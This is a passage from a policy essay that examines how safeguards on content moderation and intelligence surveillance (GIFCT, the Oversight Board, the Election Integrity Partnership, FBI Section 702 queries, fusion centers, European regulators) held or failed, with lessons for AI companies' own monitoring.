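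The studios that wanted pirate sites blocked went to BT, which owned the filter, and did not have to persuade the Internet Watch Foundation to list the sites. BT had already shown that blocking was possible and affordable by blocking child abuse images. An AI company that builds a scanner for bioweapons requests could end up in BT's position if a government later wanted it to look for something else. Defining the first target narrowly would not help, because the limit would have to apply to the scanner itself.

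The court's decision is defensible. The studios had to argue in public, BT could object, and the judge dealt with one named site under an Act of Parliament. That is much better than a private call from a ministry. It also fits Kornweitz's account of creep better than Koops's, since the expansion happened in open court.

### One list shared by many companies

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its main tool is a hash-sharing database. When a member company finds a terrorist video, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and adds it to the database. Other members compute hashes of the files their users upload and look for matches. A match means that the file resembles one that another company considered terrorist material, and each member then applies its own rules. Sharing hashes lets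 the companies cooperate without sending each other videos, but nobody can tell what an entry stands for by looking at it.

At first GIFCT's members limited the database to groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. He belonged to no listed group, so the database's scope did not cover his video, which the members wanted to remove. GIFCT created a procedure for sharing hashes of attackers' own footage and later extended the database to other material, such as their manifestos.

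GIFCT's change is hard to object to, but it replaced a test that any outsider could check, whether the UN had listed the group, with one that needs judgment, whether an attack is of the right kind. BSR, a consultancy that assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights in 2021, called for more transparency and outside scrutiny. Progress since then has been slow. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a working group was reviewing what belonged in the database in 2024, and academics who study terrorism helped it draw up recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025.

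GIFCT (2025) reported that the database held 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, and that members activated their joint response to attacks seven times that year. They activated it 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT attributes the activations to terrorist and extremist activity. It also revised the response procedure in 2025, so an outsider can't tell how much of the increase came from the revision.

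Neither figure shows how many of the 408,000 items are mistakes, but an audit of a random sample could estimate the number. If 1% of the entries, or about 4,080, were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them 95% of the time. An auditor would need the original files, because a hash doesn't show what a file contains, but could review 300 files in a few days.

GIFCT now shares information about people as well as hashes, the digital fingerprints of files that it began with. Its members-only portal, Compass, holds "intel bulletins" and a wiki about the events that triggered a joint response and the "actors" involved, according to GIFCT's *2025* (2025). Most of these actors are presumably attackers, whom companies have good reason to know about. GIFCT's investigators' group seems aware of the risk of sharing more. In GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support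 Member T&S Efforts*, the group made further sharing conditional on "appropriate guardrails" and consultation with people who work on human rights.

AI companies that exchange signatures of malicious code would have the same problem. If one company wrongly marked the doctoral student's demonstration as an attack tool, its partners could remove every copy without reading her post, and a correction would help her only if it reached all of them.

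### Police referrals and trusted flaggers

A referral unit is a police team that searches for terrorist material online and asks websites to remove it. Because a referral is only a request, no judge reviews it, and the website decides whether to remove the material.

In April 2019 the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library in the United States, reported that a series of removal requests had identified more than 550 of its web addresses as terrorist propaganda. These included the main pages for Project Gutenberg's free books, the Smithsonian and recordings of the Grateful Dead, according to TeleRead's *French officials label Internet Archive public domain content terrorist* (2019). Others led to scholarly articles and broadcasts produced by the US government. A separate French police notice gave the Archive 24 hours to remove a commentary on the Quran and mentioned possible blocking,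 according to the Archive.

The Internet Archive first blamed the referral unit of Europol, the EU police agency, because the emails came from a Europol address. In a correction to *Official EU Agencies Falsely Report More Than 550 Archive.org URLs* (2019), it identified the sender as France's national unit, which had used Europol's software. Europol told the Archive that it had no role in the national units' criteria. Websites that received these emails therefore saw the name of an agency that had not checked the contents.

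The BBC's *Internet Archive denies hosting 'terrorist' content* reported that the Archive had one hour to comply with removal requests. That deadline seems to come from a law that the European Parliament was about to vote on. Statewatch's *EU* reprinted the Archive's argument that a one-hour rule would force it to take pages down automatically and review them afterwards. The EU adopted the deadline in 2021, but for formal removal orders, and the law exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research.

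Nobody knows what share of the French unit's referrals were errors like these, since there was no public list of them. The mistakes became public because staff at the Archive read the emails and wrote about them. A company with less time or less interest in old books might have deleted the pages without telling anyone. Publishing the requests, as GitHub does with the takedown requests it receives, would have exposed the same errors without relying on staff to write about them.

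The EU has since written a rule for organisations that send bad reports into its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Under the Act, a national regulator can name an expert organisation a "trusted flagger", and platforms must then deal with its reports first. Trusted flaggers may report only illegal content, must be independent of the platforms, and must publish yearly accounts of what they reported and what happened. Fast channels can greatly speed up removal. *Webinar Recap*, from INHOPE, an association of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, compares removal times of 1.4 days within its network and up to 41 days outside it.

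If a platform finds that a trusted flagger has sent a significant number of inaccurate or poorly supported reports, it tells the regulator. If the regulator sees grounds to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation and can revoke it afterwards. A few hundred false reports about public-domain books would have made a strong case. But the rule works only if platforms check the reports. A platform that deletes whatever a trusted flagger reports will never collect evidence against the flagger. Other people can also complain to the regulator, but few users find out who reported them. There is no well-known case of a suspension, so the rule is untested.

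### An appeal body that Meta pays for

The Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a particular post, but it only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations.

The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) concerns a request that London's Metropolitan Police emailed to Meta in January 2022 about "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is popular among young Black people in Britain, and its performers often boast of street violence. The police feared the track would provoke retaliation between gangs, but they did not claim it broke the law. Meta removed a 21-second clip from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers, along with 52 posts on other accounts. It then added the clip to a bank of banned videos, which works much like GIFCT's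 database, and used the bank to remove the track another 112 times. In an earlier case the Board had warned that such banks can multiply the effect of a single wrong decision.

Meta's rule on veiled threats requires two signals, for example a reference to violence and local knowledge that the reference could lead to harm. The police pointed Meta to the track and then supplied the local knowledge, so the second signal did not independently check the first. Meta also misunderstood the lyrics, taking "mash" to mean cannabis when the Board's experts said it meant a gun. As with Meta and the police, an AI company has only one opinion if the same partner both flags an account and explains why it is suspicious.

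Meta normally allows no appeal when its specialist staff make a decision, and they handle nearly all police requests. This user got an appeal only because a human error sent it to an ordinary reviewer, who restored the clip. Eight days later the police wrote again and Meta removed the clip again. Meta did not tell the user either time that the police had asked for the removal.

The Board overturned the removal in November 2022, ten months after the clip came down. It had found no evidence of a credible threat, and the full track was still available on streaming services without any sign that it had caused violence. While the case was pending, an automatic process permanently deleted Chinx (OS)'s account because Meta's penalty had pushed it over its limit. The Board had heard the case only because Meta chose to refer it. It asked Meta to let users appeal such decisions directly, and Meta was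 still posting updates on that recommendation in *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* more than two years later.

Meta declined to tell the Board how often the police made such requests, so the Board asked the police under freedom of information law. The police replied that from June 2021 to May 2022 they had sent social media and streaming companies 286 requests about music, all concerning drill, and that 255 had led to removals. After the Board published its ruling, the police corrected the figures to 992 requests and 879 removals, a removal rate of 89%.

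When every request concerns one genre, the genre has in effect become the target, although these numbers don't prove prejudice, because the police may have had a single team looking for gang violence online. The fusion center analysts similarly went from monitoring conduct to monitoring a subject when they filed complaints about data centers alongside threats.

Meta funds the Board through a trust, which it set up with $130 million in 2019 and topped up with $150 million in 2022. Meta can't cut off the money immediately after a ruling it dislikes, though the Board will depend on Meta again when the trust runs low. So far the Board seems to have ruled independently in individual cases. In the drill case, Meta said it judged police requests independently, and the Board wrote that "Meta's say-so is not enough". Meta has more influence over which cases the Board sees and what it learns about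 them. It answered 23 of the Board's 26 written questions but refused, among other things, to provide data on police requests.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a University of Washington centre, the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab formed the Election Integrity Partnership to track false claims about the US election. According to its report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), the partnership's remit covered false information about voting procedures, intimidation of voters, encouragement to commit fraud, and false or misleading claims meant to delegitimise the results.

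Analysts, most of them undergraduates, logged each rumour in a "ticket". Outsiders could send tips, and the researchers invited both main parties to do so. When a post seemed to break a platform's rules significantly, the analysts sometimes passed the ticket to the platform.

The last of the four categories was the hardest to apply, and it accounted for 72% of the tickets. A claim that officials stole an election usually mixes facts with opinions about politicians, whereas a post that gives the wrong date for an election is simply false.

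The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Green, Bishop Uncover New Evidence* (2023), a statement by the committee's Republican leaders, accused the Partnership of "censorship laundering". On this view, officials had got round the First Amendment by working with academics who asked the platforms to act against lawful speech. The Partnership's own report noted that no federal agency had authority over election misinformation from domestic sources, and called this "a critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill". Supporters will read that as private citizens properly doing what the state may not, while critics will see a way round a limit that exists for good reason.

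The Partnership's critics and defenders cite much the same figures. In a hostile account, *How the Federal-Private Speech Police Operated in 2020* (2023), RealClearInvestigations reports that the Partnership produced 639 tickets covering 4,784 web addresses, and that platforms labelled, removed or otherwise restricted 35% of them. Renée DiResta, who helped lead the project at Stanford, also says that platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), she writes that most of the rest received labels, and that the material removed was almost entirely threats, phishing and fake official accounts. She was a defendant in the litigation, so her description of the removed posts deserves some caution. But platforms plainly felt free to ignore the researchers, whereas they seldom ignored the Metropolitan Police.

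The best evidence about the remit comes from a lawsuit against the researchers. On 8 September 2020 the Democratic National Committee sent the Partnership more than 200 web pages and posts. One was by Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist who wanted her followers to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 emergency. An analyst marked it as out of scope because it had nothing to do with the election, and the lawsuit turned up no sign that anybody passed it to Facebook. The Partnership's written limit on its remit stopped the researchers from acting on an opponent's political speech that a major party had sent them.

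The limit applied to only one project, and a limit of that kind doesn't stop the same team from starting another on a new subject. During the vaccine rollout, several of the same researchers ran the Virality Project, which studied rumours about COVID-19 vaccines, a subject much closer to the one the analyst had just ruled out. They did so openly, and DiResta says they sent few tickets to platforms.

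Two lawsuits followed, and neither settled the question of principle. Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government over its contacts with platforms. In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty barred agencies from working with the Observatory and its two projects. Stanford University (2023) protested to the Supreme Court that it was not a defendant. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs had no standing because they had not shown that the officials caused their injury. The majority called many of the lower court's findings "clearly erroneous" but did not decide whether the government had gone too far, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning* (2024). Jameel Jaffer, a free speech lawyer, told NPR that the court "hasn't given us a lot to work with" on the rules for such cases.

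The states then settled with the Trump administration. Under a consent decree of March 2026, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the government's cybersecurity agency may not threaten five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. Officials may still give platforms information that "the companies are free to use as they wish", according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The encyclopedia describes the ban as permanent, while Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that it lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' accounts. If courts applied the same distinction between threats and information to AI, an agency could send an AI company the name of a critic, and the company could ban the critic's account, as long as nobody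 had threatened the company.

Hines and Jim Hoft of the website The Gateway Pundit also sued the researchers themselves. Their complaint described the projects as "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history". Doughty allowed them to demand documents, found nothing connecting the researchers to any action against the plaintiffs, and dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. DiResta (2026) reported in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that the Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed in November, again for lack of standing.

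By then the Observatory was largely gone. DiResta writes that Stanford spent millions on the legal fight and that she lost her job because of the attacks. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) reports that other researchers cut back their work or moved on. Stanford said in 2024, according to The Verge, that the work would continue under new leadership, but DiResta and Techdirt both describe a closure. The courts rejected the charge against the researchers only after three years, by which time it had done most of its damage.

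Part of that damage came from critics' repeated claim that the Partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. The figure was the Partnership's own count, made after the election, of tweets that belonged to the most viral rumours. A hostile reader could similarly say that the Loss of Control Observatory "surveilled" every one of the millions of posts its search collected. A monitor can make such claims harder to sustain by publishing separate counts of what its software collected, what a person read and what it passed on.

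Congress obtained the researchers' tickets, and the House Judiciary Committee published data from them. Outsiders could finally check the researchers' work, which eventually helped the researchers. But the release also exposed records of ordinary people's posts to an audience the researchers had not chosen. A subpoena can expose any AI monitor's archive in the same way, and the surest protection is to keep records only briefly.

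### Which mechanisms held

| Mechanism | Who pushed against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition of content | Film studios, for the British filter; the Democratic National Committee, for the Partnership | Held in part |
| Public log | Nobody: the Oversight Board publishes its rulings, but no public log covered the London police requests, the French referrals or the shared hashes | Untested |
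| Binding appeal | The Metropolitan Police, who asked Meta twice to remove a song | Held in part |
| Court review | Film studios and, later, the critics of the Partnership | Failed to stop the British expansion; left the American question open |
| Industry funding | Meta, the Oversight Board's only funder, which lost the drill case | Held in part for the Board; untested for GIFCT |

The narrow definitions worked best where someone applied them to each item and recorded the result, as the Partnership's analyst did. A legal definition has an advantage over one that researchers write themselves, because the monitor can't quietly revise it. GIFCT gave up that advantage after Christchurch for reasons most people would accept.

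Public logs matter more than their verdict suggests. Exposure came only after the event, through the Internet Archive's blog, a freedom of information request and a congressional subpoena. Late disclosure can also be unreliable. In the police figures, the first answer understated the number of requests by a factor of more than three. If the recipient logged each request at the time, the record would be much harder to get wrong.

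A binding appeal is of little use unless the affected person can start it and the company preserves what it has removed until the appeal is over. Neither was true for Chinx (OS). An AI company could easily write both requirements into its rules on banned accounts.

Courts heard the losing side each time, but they ruled on narrower questions than the public was asking. Mr Justice Arnold decided whether a statute allowed one order, and he had no reason to consider what else the filter might later block. The American judges decided whether particular plaintiffs could sue. If a legislature wants courts to limit what a monitoring tool may be used for, it has to pass a law on that subject.

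The Oversight Board's trust is some evidence that a body can rule against the company that pays for it. The Partnership's money came mainly from foundations and public research grants, with some help from Microsoft, so the platforms it watched had little hold over it. That independence didn't save the Observatory, whose critics could make it expensive to keep and whose host university could close it. The proposed AI monitor's cap on each funder's share wouldn't protect it from the same pressures. It would also need money set aside for lawyers and a host that had agreed in advance not to drop it during a lawsuit.

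## The record of intelligence oversight

Outsiders seldom see the files of content moderation bodies. But in the United States, a court, Congress and several sets of auditors have examined intelligence agencies for decades and published a good deal of what they found. Readers can therefore see which controls changed analysts' behavior and which ones analysts worked around.

### From the Church Committee to the FBI's "assessments"

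In 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. The files led reporters to COINTELPRO, a secret FBI effort, begun in 1956, to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. A Senate committee under Frank Church reported in 1976 that FBI headquarters had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. An investigation into whether a group might have dangerous connections has no clear end point. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, for about 25 years to see whether it had Communist connections, although an early report had noted that the group tended to steer clear of Communists.

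Attorney General Edward Levi responded in 1976 with guidelines for the FBI. Before agents could open a full investigation of a domestic group, they needed "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that it was using or might use violence in breach of federal law. The FBI's domestic security investigations fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by the autumn of 1976. Most of that drop came before the guidelines took effect, while senators and reporters were scrutinizing the bureau, so the guidelines explain only part of it.

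The FBI guidelines were also only Justice Department policy, so later attorneys general could rewrite them. In 1983 William French Smith lowered the threshold to a "reasonable indication" of crime. In 2002 John Ashcroft let agents attend public events and search the web for signs of terrorism without a lead. In 2008 Michael Mukasey created the "assessment", an inquiry that requires an authorised purpose but no facts suggesting wrongdoing. During an assessment, agents can interview people, follow them and use informants. They may not open one solely because of what somebody has said, but having one other reason is enough to meet that rule.

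Checks on FBI assessments are weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules, and that the FBI itself thinks this undercounts them (GAO 2026). Justice Department auditors visit each field office about every four years and review a sample. If an agent opened an unjustified assessment of an AI critic today, an outsider might not see it until 2030, if at all.

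### How the FBI came to search foreign intelligence for Americans

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after the Church Committee's report. Under the act, the government generally must show a special court probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners outside the country. The court approves general procedures once a year, and American communications companies must then hand over the messages of the people the agencies select.

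A target of Section 702 surveillance need not have done anything wrong. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), an explainer by critics of the programme, gives the example of a journalist in London whose sources in the British government might tell him something about relations with the United States. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

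The agencies may not target Americans, but when an American writes to a target, the message goes into a database that analysts can search for the American's name, telephone number or email address. Officially, these searches are called "U.S. person queries", a term that also covers permanent residents and some companies. Critics call them backdoor searches, because the agency reads an American's messages without the warrant it would otherwise need. Officials reply that a search collects nothing new and may clear an innocent person. Congress accepted the practice when it renewed the law in 2018, so this expansion happened openly, like that of the British piracy filter.

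An agent could lawfully search for an American only with specific facts suggesting that the search would turn up foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. Justice Department auditors found few problems at first, but from about 2016 they found a growing number of searches without such facts. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ OIG, 2025) describes what followed. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The FBI responded by making agents record a reason for each search for an American, but they could pick the reason from a drop-down menu.

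The worst known abuses came after that reform. In 2020 and 2021 agents searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Convenience probably explains these searches better than partisanship, since the targets came from both left and right. Agents could enter a long list of names as a "batch job" under one justification, and many did so to see whether the database held anything bad about anyone on the list. A threat analyst at an AI company with a list of everyone who ever posted a jailbreak would have the same temptation.

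Some agents did not know they were searching the foreign database, because the FBI's systems included it automatically unless they opted out. The designers had worried that somebody would otherwise miss a warning of an attack.

### What brought the number down

The FBI counts each search term once, however often agents use it, and its annual counts run from December to November. The figures for the last three years come from ODNI, and the earlier two come from The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

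| Count year | FBI searches for Americans | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | June and August: agents must opt in to search the data. June: a lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more |
| 2022 | 119,383 | March: senior officials must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | June: escalating penalties for careless searches. September: a lawyer must approve every batch, and the FBI takes the data out of its multi-database search tool |
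| 2024 | 5,518 | April: a lawyer must approve each search for an American, and the Justice Department must audit each one |
| 2025 | 7,413 | March: the FBI tells staff that its audit office will lose its separate status |

The total fell by 96% between 2021 and 2022. The new default setting is the most likely main cause, because it affected every agent and every search and ended unintended searches. 2022 was also the first full year under the new setting. But lawyers began approving large batches in the same month as the first change of default, and one batch could add thousands of terms. DOJ OIG did not try to measure the effect of any single reform, because so many had taken effect within a few years.

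The case for approval rules is strongest for batch jobs. Agents ran 153 of them between March and November 2022 and 45 in the same months of 2023. After September 2023, when every batch needed a lawyer's approval, they ran two in nine months. Auditors had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021, and they have found two since September 2023. The approval rule for single searches took effect in April 2024. The recorded total fell by 90% in that count year, although some of the drop must be because batches had nearly disappeared.

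Agents became more careful, but improper searches for Americans fell mostly because the FBI searched for Americans less. Of the searches that auditors reviewed in 2021, about 9.4% failed the legal standard. Of the 4,732 searches for Americans described in notices to the court between July 2024 and March 2025, 31 failed, or 0.66%, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the error rate fell by a factor of about 14 while the number of searches fell by a factor of about 400. Some field offices did much worse than average. In one field division, 46 of 396 audited searches failed.

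Rules that relied on agents to explain their own searches worked worst. The court doubted that choosing a reason from a menu counted as an explanation, and in late 2021 the FBI began requiring agents to write their own. Auditors still found that some agents used a workaround to read the results without ever entering a reason. This continued until September 2023, when the FBI changed its software to require a reason before running the search.

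Outside audits did not directly lower the total, but hardly any of the other changes would have happened without them. Auditors found the violations, the government had to report them to the court, and the court's rebukes pushed the Justice Department's leaders to order changes that the FBI had not made on its own. Five years passed between the first rise in improper searches and the change of default, and the court kept approving the programme while criticising it.

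The fall in searches may have done harm. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that agents had become too nervous to run searches they should run, and might miss a threat. Any harm is hard to measure. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported in 2023 that the government had offered it little justification for the value of nearly five million searches between 2019 and 2022.

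### Protection for politicians, journalists and academics

A March 2022 rule covers the searches most likely to harm dissent. It requires agents to get the approval of the FBI's deputy director before searching for a politician, candidate, political organisation or journalist. Paul Abbate, who held that post until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had turned down several requests, some because of how they would look and some because agents could get the information in a less intrusive way. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. The rule appears to have held, but the evidence is these two witnesses' recollections, which nobody can check because the FBI records only the requests it approves.

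Congress wrote the rule into law in 2024 and barred political appointees from taking part in the approvals. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee. The FBI appointed him to a career position and said the ban therefore did not apply to him. He declined to be interviewed for the DOJ OIG review, which found no violation of the ban. One witness said that Bongino's approach at first resembled Abbate's.

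Writing safeguards into law can weaken them if legislators leave some out, as happened to academics in the same law. From 2022 the FBI had required a lawyer's approval for searches with an "academic nexus". Congress left that category off its list in 2024, and the FBI then dropped the requirement. A lawyer still has to approve any search for an American, which gives American scholars some protection, but nobody has to consider the implications of searching for a person because of her research.

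### Searches that nobody counted

In August 2024 Justice Department overseers found that a filter in one FBI system let agents pick a name from a list of everyone who had communicated with a target and then read that person's messages. Agents had used the filter without recording a reason, getting a lawyer's approval or adding to the count of searches. The department concluded that each pick was itself a search, and the FBI switched the filter off by early 2025. The court noted that the department lacked the historical data to tell whether the searches were lawful.

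The rules applied when an agent typed a name into a search box, but not when he clicked on one. An AI threat team that requires approval for searches on named people could have the same gap if its analysts can ask a chatbot who else took part in a discussion.

The missing searches make the official figures hard to trust, some more than others. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people at the FBI searched the data in the year after April 2024. Raising the 2024 total to the 2023 level would have taken about 51,600 uncounted searches for Americans, or 21 to 34 per person, which is plausible. Raising it to the 2021 level would have taken nearly three million, or at least 1,200 per person. The large fall after 2021 therefore very probably happened, but the fall in 2024 may be much smaller than it looks. If agents were already using the filter in 2023, that year's total is also too low.

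On 17 March 2026 the court renewed its approval of the programme for a year, but the judge objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing that relies on press reports, concludes that the FBI had been using another filter without following the 2024 rules, this time apparently with the Justice Department's agreement. If that is right, the totals for 2025 are also too low, including those for the NSA and the CIA. The opinion is classified, and the public knows of the objection only because journalists reported it, according to The American Prospect (2026). Two senior senators asked the government to publish the opinion within 15 days, but it had not done so by 22 June.

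A limit on how long the FBI may keep data failed because of a coding error. The FBI generally has to delete unreviewed material within five years after the certification under which the government collected it expires. A software update in November 2020 introduced an error that stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chat records without attachments. The FBI improperly kept 72,391,011 items, some of them collected under other FISA powers. Staff opened 130,514 of these after the deletion date and passed on information from them 193 times. By December 2024 the FBI had deleted all but 380. The limit held in part, because the court's questions eventually led the FBI to enforce it, but for years nobody had checked that the deletion program was working.

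### The expiry date and the oversight board

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date and has twice used its renewal to tighten oversight. The 2018 renewal required the FBI to keep records of its searches for information about Americans, and the 2024 renewal added the approval and audit rules. In 2026 members of both parties refused to renew the section without reforms. Congress postponed the April deadline, then let the section lapse on 12 June.

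Surveillance has continued despite the lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), any order in force on the day of the lapse remains in force until it expires, which for the court's latest approval is March 2027. The court can still oversee those orders until then. After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target. McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports that some lawmakers worried companies would use the lapse to challenge the government's demands in court, but that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. In 2008, when an earlier law expired, the court ruled that demands issued before the expiry were still binding.

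In June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to find other ways to watch the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Baratta (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, that some senators want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to finish before January because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Bills already before Congress include one that would renew the section unchanged and one that would require a warrant to read Americans' messages. The section's expiry removed the legal basis for new approvals, but surveillance under existing ones can continue until March.

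Oversight has weakened in the meantime. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the five-seat oversight board, leaving one Republican, two members short of a quorum. A federal judge ruled in May that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold. The board still published a report in September 2025. According to ODNI's summary, the agencies had updated their policies to comply with a 2022 executive order on privacy. The board's most useful work in 2023 was on whether analysts follow such policies, which is a much harder question than whether the agencies have written the right ones.

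The FBI's own audit office, which Attorney General William Barr had authorised in 2020 to improve compliance, always had more than a dozen vacant posts. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division, and its head resigned the next month. Under the 2024 law, the Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American was also to expire no later than April 2026. The Brennan Center argues that this leaves the court and Congress exposed, because they do no audits of their own and rely on what the executive branch reports. That seems right, since the court learned about the filter only because Justice Department staff went looking.

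The board's independence failed when it was tested. Congress funded it, its members served fixed terms, and its reports had embarrassed governments of both parties, but the president could quickly dismiss a majority of its members. An AI monitor would need a rule on who can remove its directors and on what grounds.

### Fusion centers and homeland security intelligence

A court oversees surveillance under Section 702, and the government publishes yearly figures on it. Fusion centers and state homeland security offices have no equivalent court or yearly count, and the public has learned about their mistakes by accident or from occasional inquiries.

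In 2010 Pennsylvania's homeland security office was paying a private contractor, the Institute of Terrorism Research and Response, about $100,000 a year for regular bulletins on threats to the state's infrastructure. The bulletins listed public hearings and a film screening that opponents of gas drilling planned to attend, as well as a gay pride festival. The office sent them to police and to gas companies. Its director, James Powers, explained in an email to a woman he mistook for a supporter of the industry that he wanted to help the companies without feeding "those groups fomenting dissent" against them. She made the email public. Governor Ed Rendell apologised and ended the contract, and Powers resigned.

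The state police commissioner told state senators that the contractor's false alarms had wasted officers' time and that the police had already lost patience with it. But no rule stopped the bulletins, and no auditor found them. A private company had collected information about lawful opponents of an industry, and a public office had given it to that industry. Police analysts, rather than a contractor, wrote the later bulletins on critics of AI data centers, but companies that build data centers would find information about their opponents just as useful.

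Two years later, a bipartisan Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of reports from Homeland Security staff at fusion centers. The investigators could not identify one that had uncovered a terrorist threat. They called the reports "oftentimes shoddy" and found that many had nothing to do with terrorism. Headquarters staff had cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, including 40 over concerns about civil liberties or privacy law. One draft was about a Muslim group's list of recommended books, and another was about a motorcycle club's leaflet telling members how to behave during police stops.

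Internal review partly worked, since it stopped nearly a third of the drafts. But the department kept the cancelled drafts for a year or more, although it had no clear right to store information about people it had decided not to report on. The doctoral student's record would have the same problem.

By 2020, the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office barred its analysts from collecting information on Americans solely to monitor speech protected by the First Amendment. That summer, during the protests in Portland, Oregon, the office sent other agencies reports about tweets by two journalists, Mike Baker of The New York Times and Benjamin Wittes of the website Lawfare, who had published leaked documents about the department's work there. As at the FBI, the word "solely" did little to restrain the office, because the leak gave analysts another reason to write the reports.

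The Washington Post revealed the reports at the end of July. The acting secretary, Chad Wolf, stopped the practice within a day, and the department moved the head of the office to another job. Department lawyers later found that the office head had pressed for more reporting on the protests, and that many of the people collecting posts were inexperienced. Some staff had objected, without effect. The rule on speech therefore failed to prevent the reports, and the practice stopped only after the newspaper revealed it.

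### How European courts and regulators have fared

Nearly every American control described so far protects Americans. The restrictions on searching by name do not protect a security researcher in Lagos or Berlin, whom the agencies may target if they expect to learn something about foreign affairs.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different view in May 2020. Journalists from several countries and Reporters Without Borders had challenged the law under which the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, monitored foreigners' communications abroad. The court ruled that the German constitution binds the German state wherever it acts, so foreigners abroad can invoke the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press. It gave parliament until the end of 2021 to write a new law with independent control and special protection for journalists and their sources. Parliament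 did so, and a new Independent Control Council, which includes judges who review surveillance measures in advance, began work in 2022. This is one of the few cases in which a safeguard clearly worked and forced a redesign. The council does most of its work in secret, so outsiders have no German equivalent of the FBI's yearly totals to show them what changed.

In Britain a minister and a senior judge must both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and an Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the agencies afterwards. This oversight depends on the agencies being candid. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept personal data for years on a system with serious known faults, without telling the judges who approved its warrants.

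Britain oversees its agencies' use of AI mainly through its general surveillance law. A 2024 amendment loosened that law for large datasets about people who can expect little or no privacy in them, which could include material that anybody can read online. Once a judge has approved a category of such data, an agency can add new datasets to it without asking the judge again. David Anderson, the lawyer whose review led to the change, had reported that the old procedure made it hard for the agencies to train machine-learning systems on data that any company could use. That complaint is fair, but an archive of a public forum might fit an approved category, and an agency could then build a system to profile the forum's members under an approval that never mentioned the forum. There is no well-known case of a judge refusing a category, so this safeguard is untested.

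The clearest defeat for a European regulator was over data retention. Police forces send Europol very large datasets, such as the contents of seized phones. Europol could lawfully keep data only about certain kinds of people, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses, but it took so long to sort the datasets that it was storing information on many people with no known link to any crime. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, reprimanded Europol in 2020. In January 2022 he ordered it to sort each new dataset within six months and delete whatever it could not sort, and gave it a year to do the same with data it already held.

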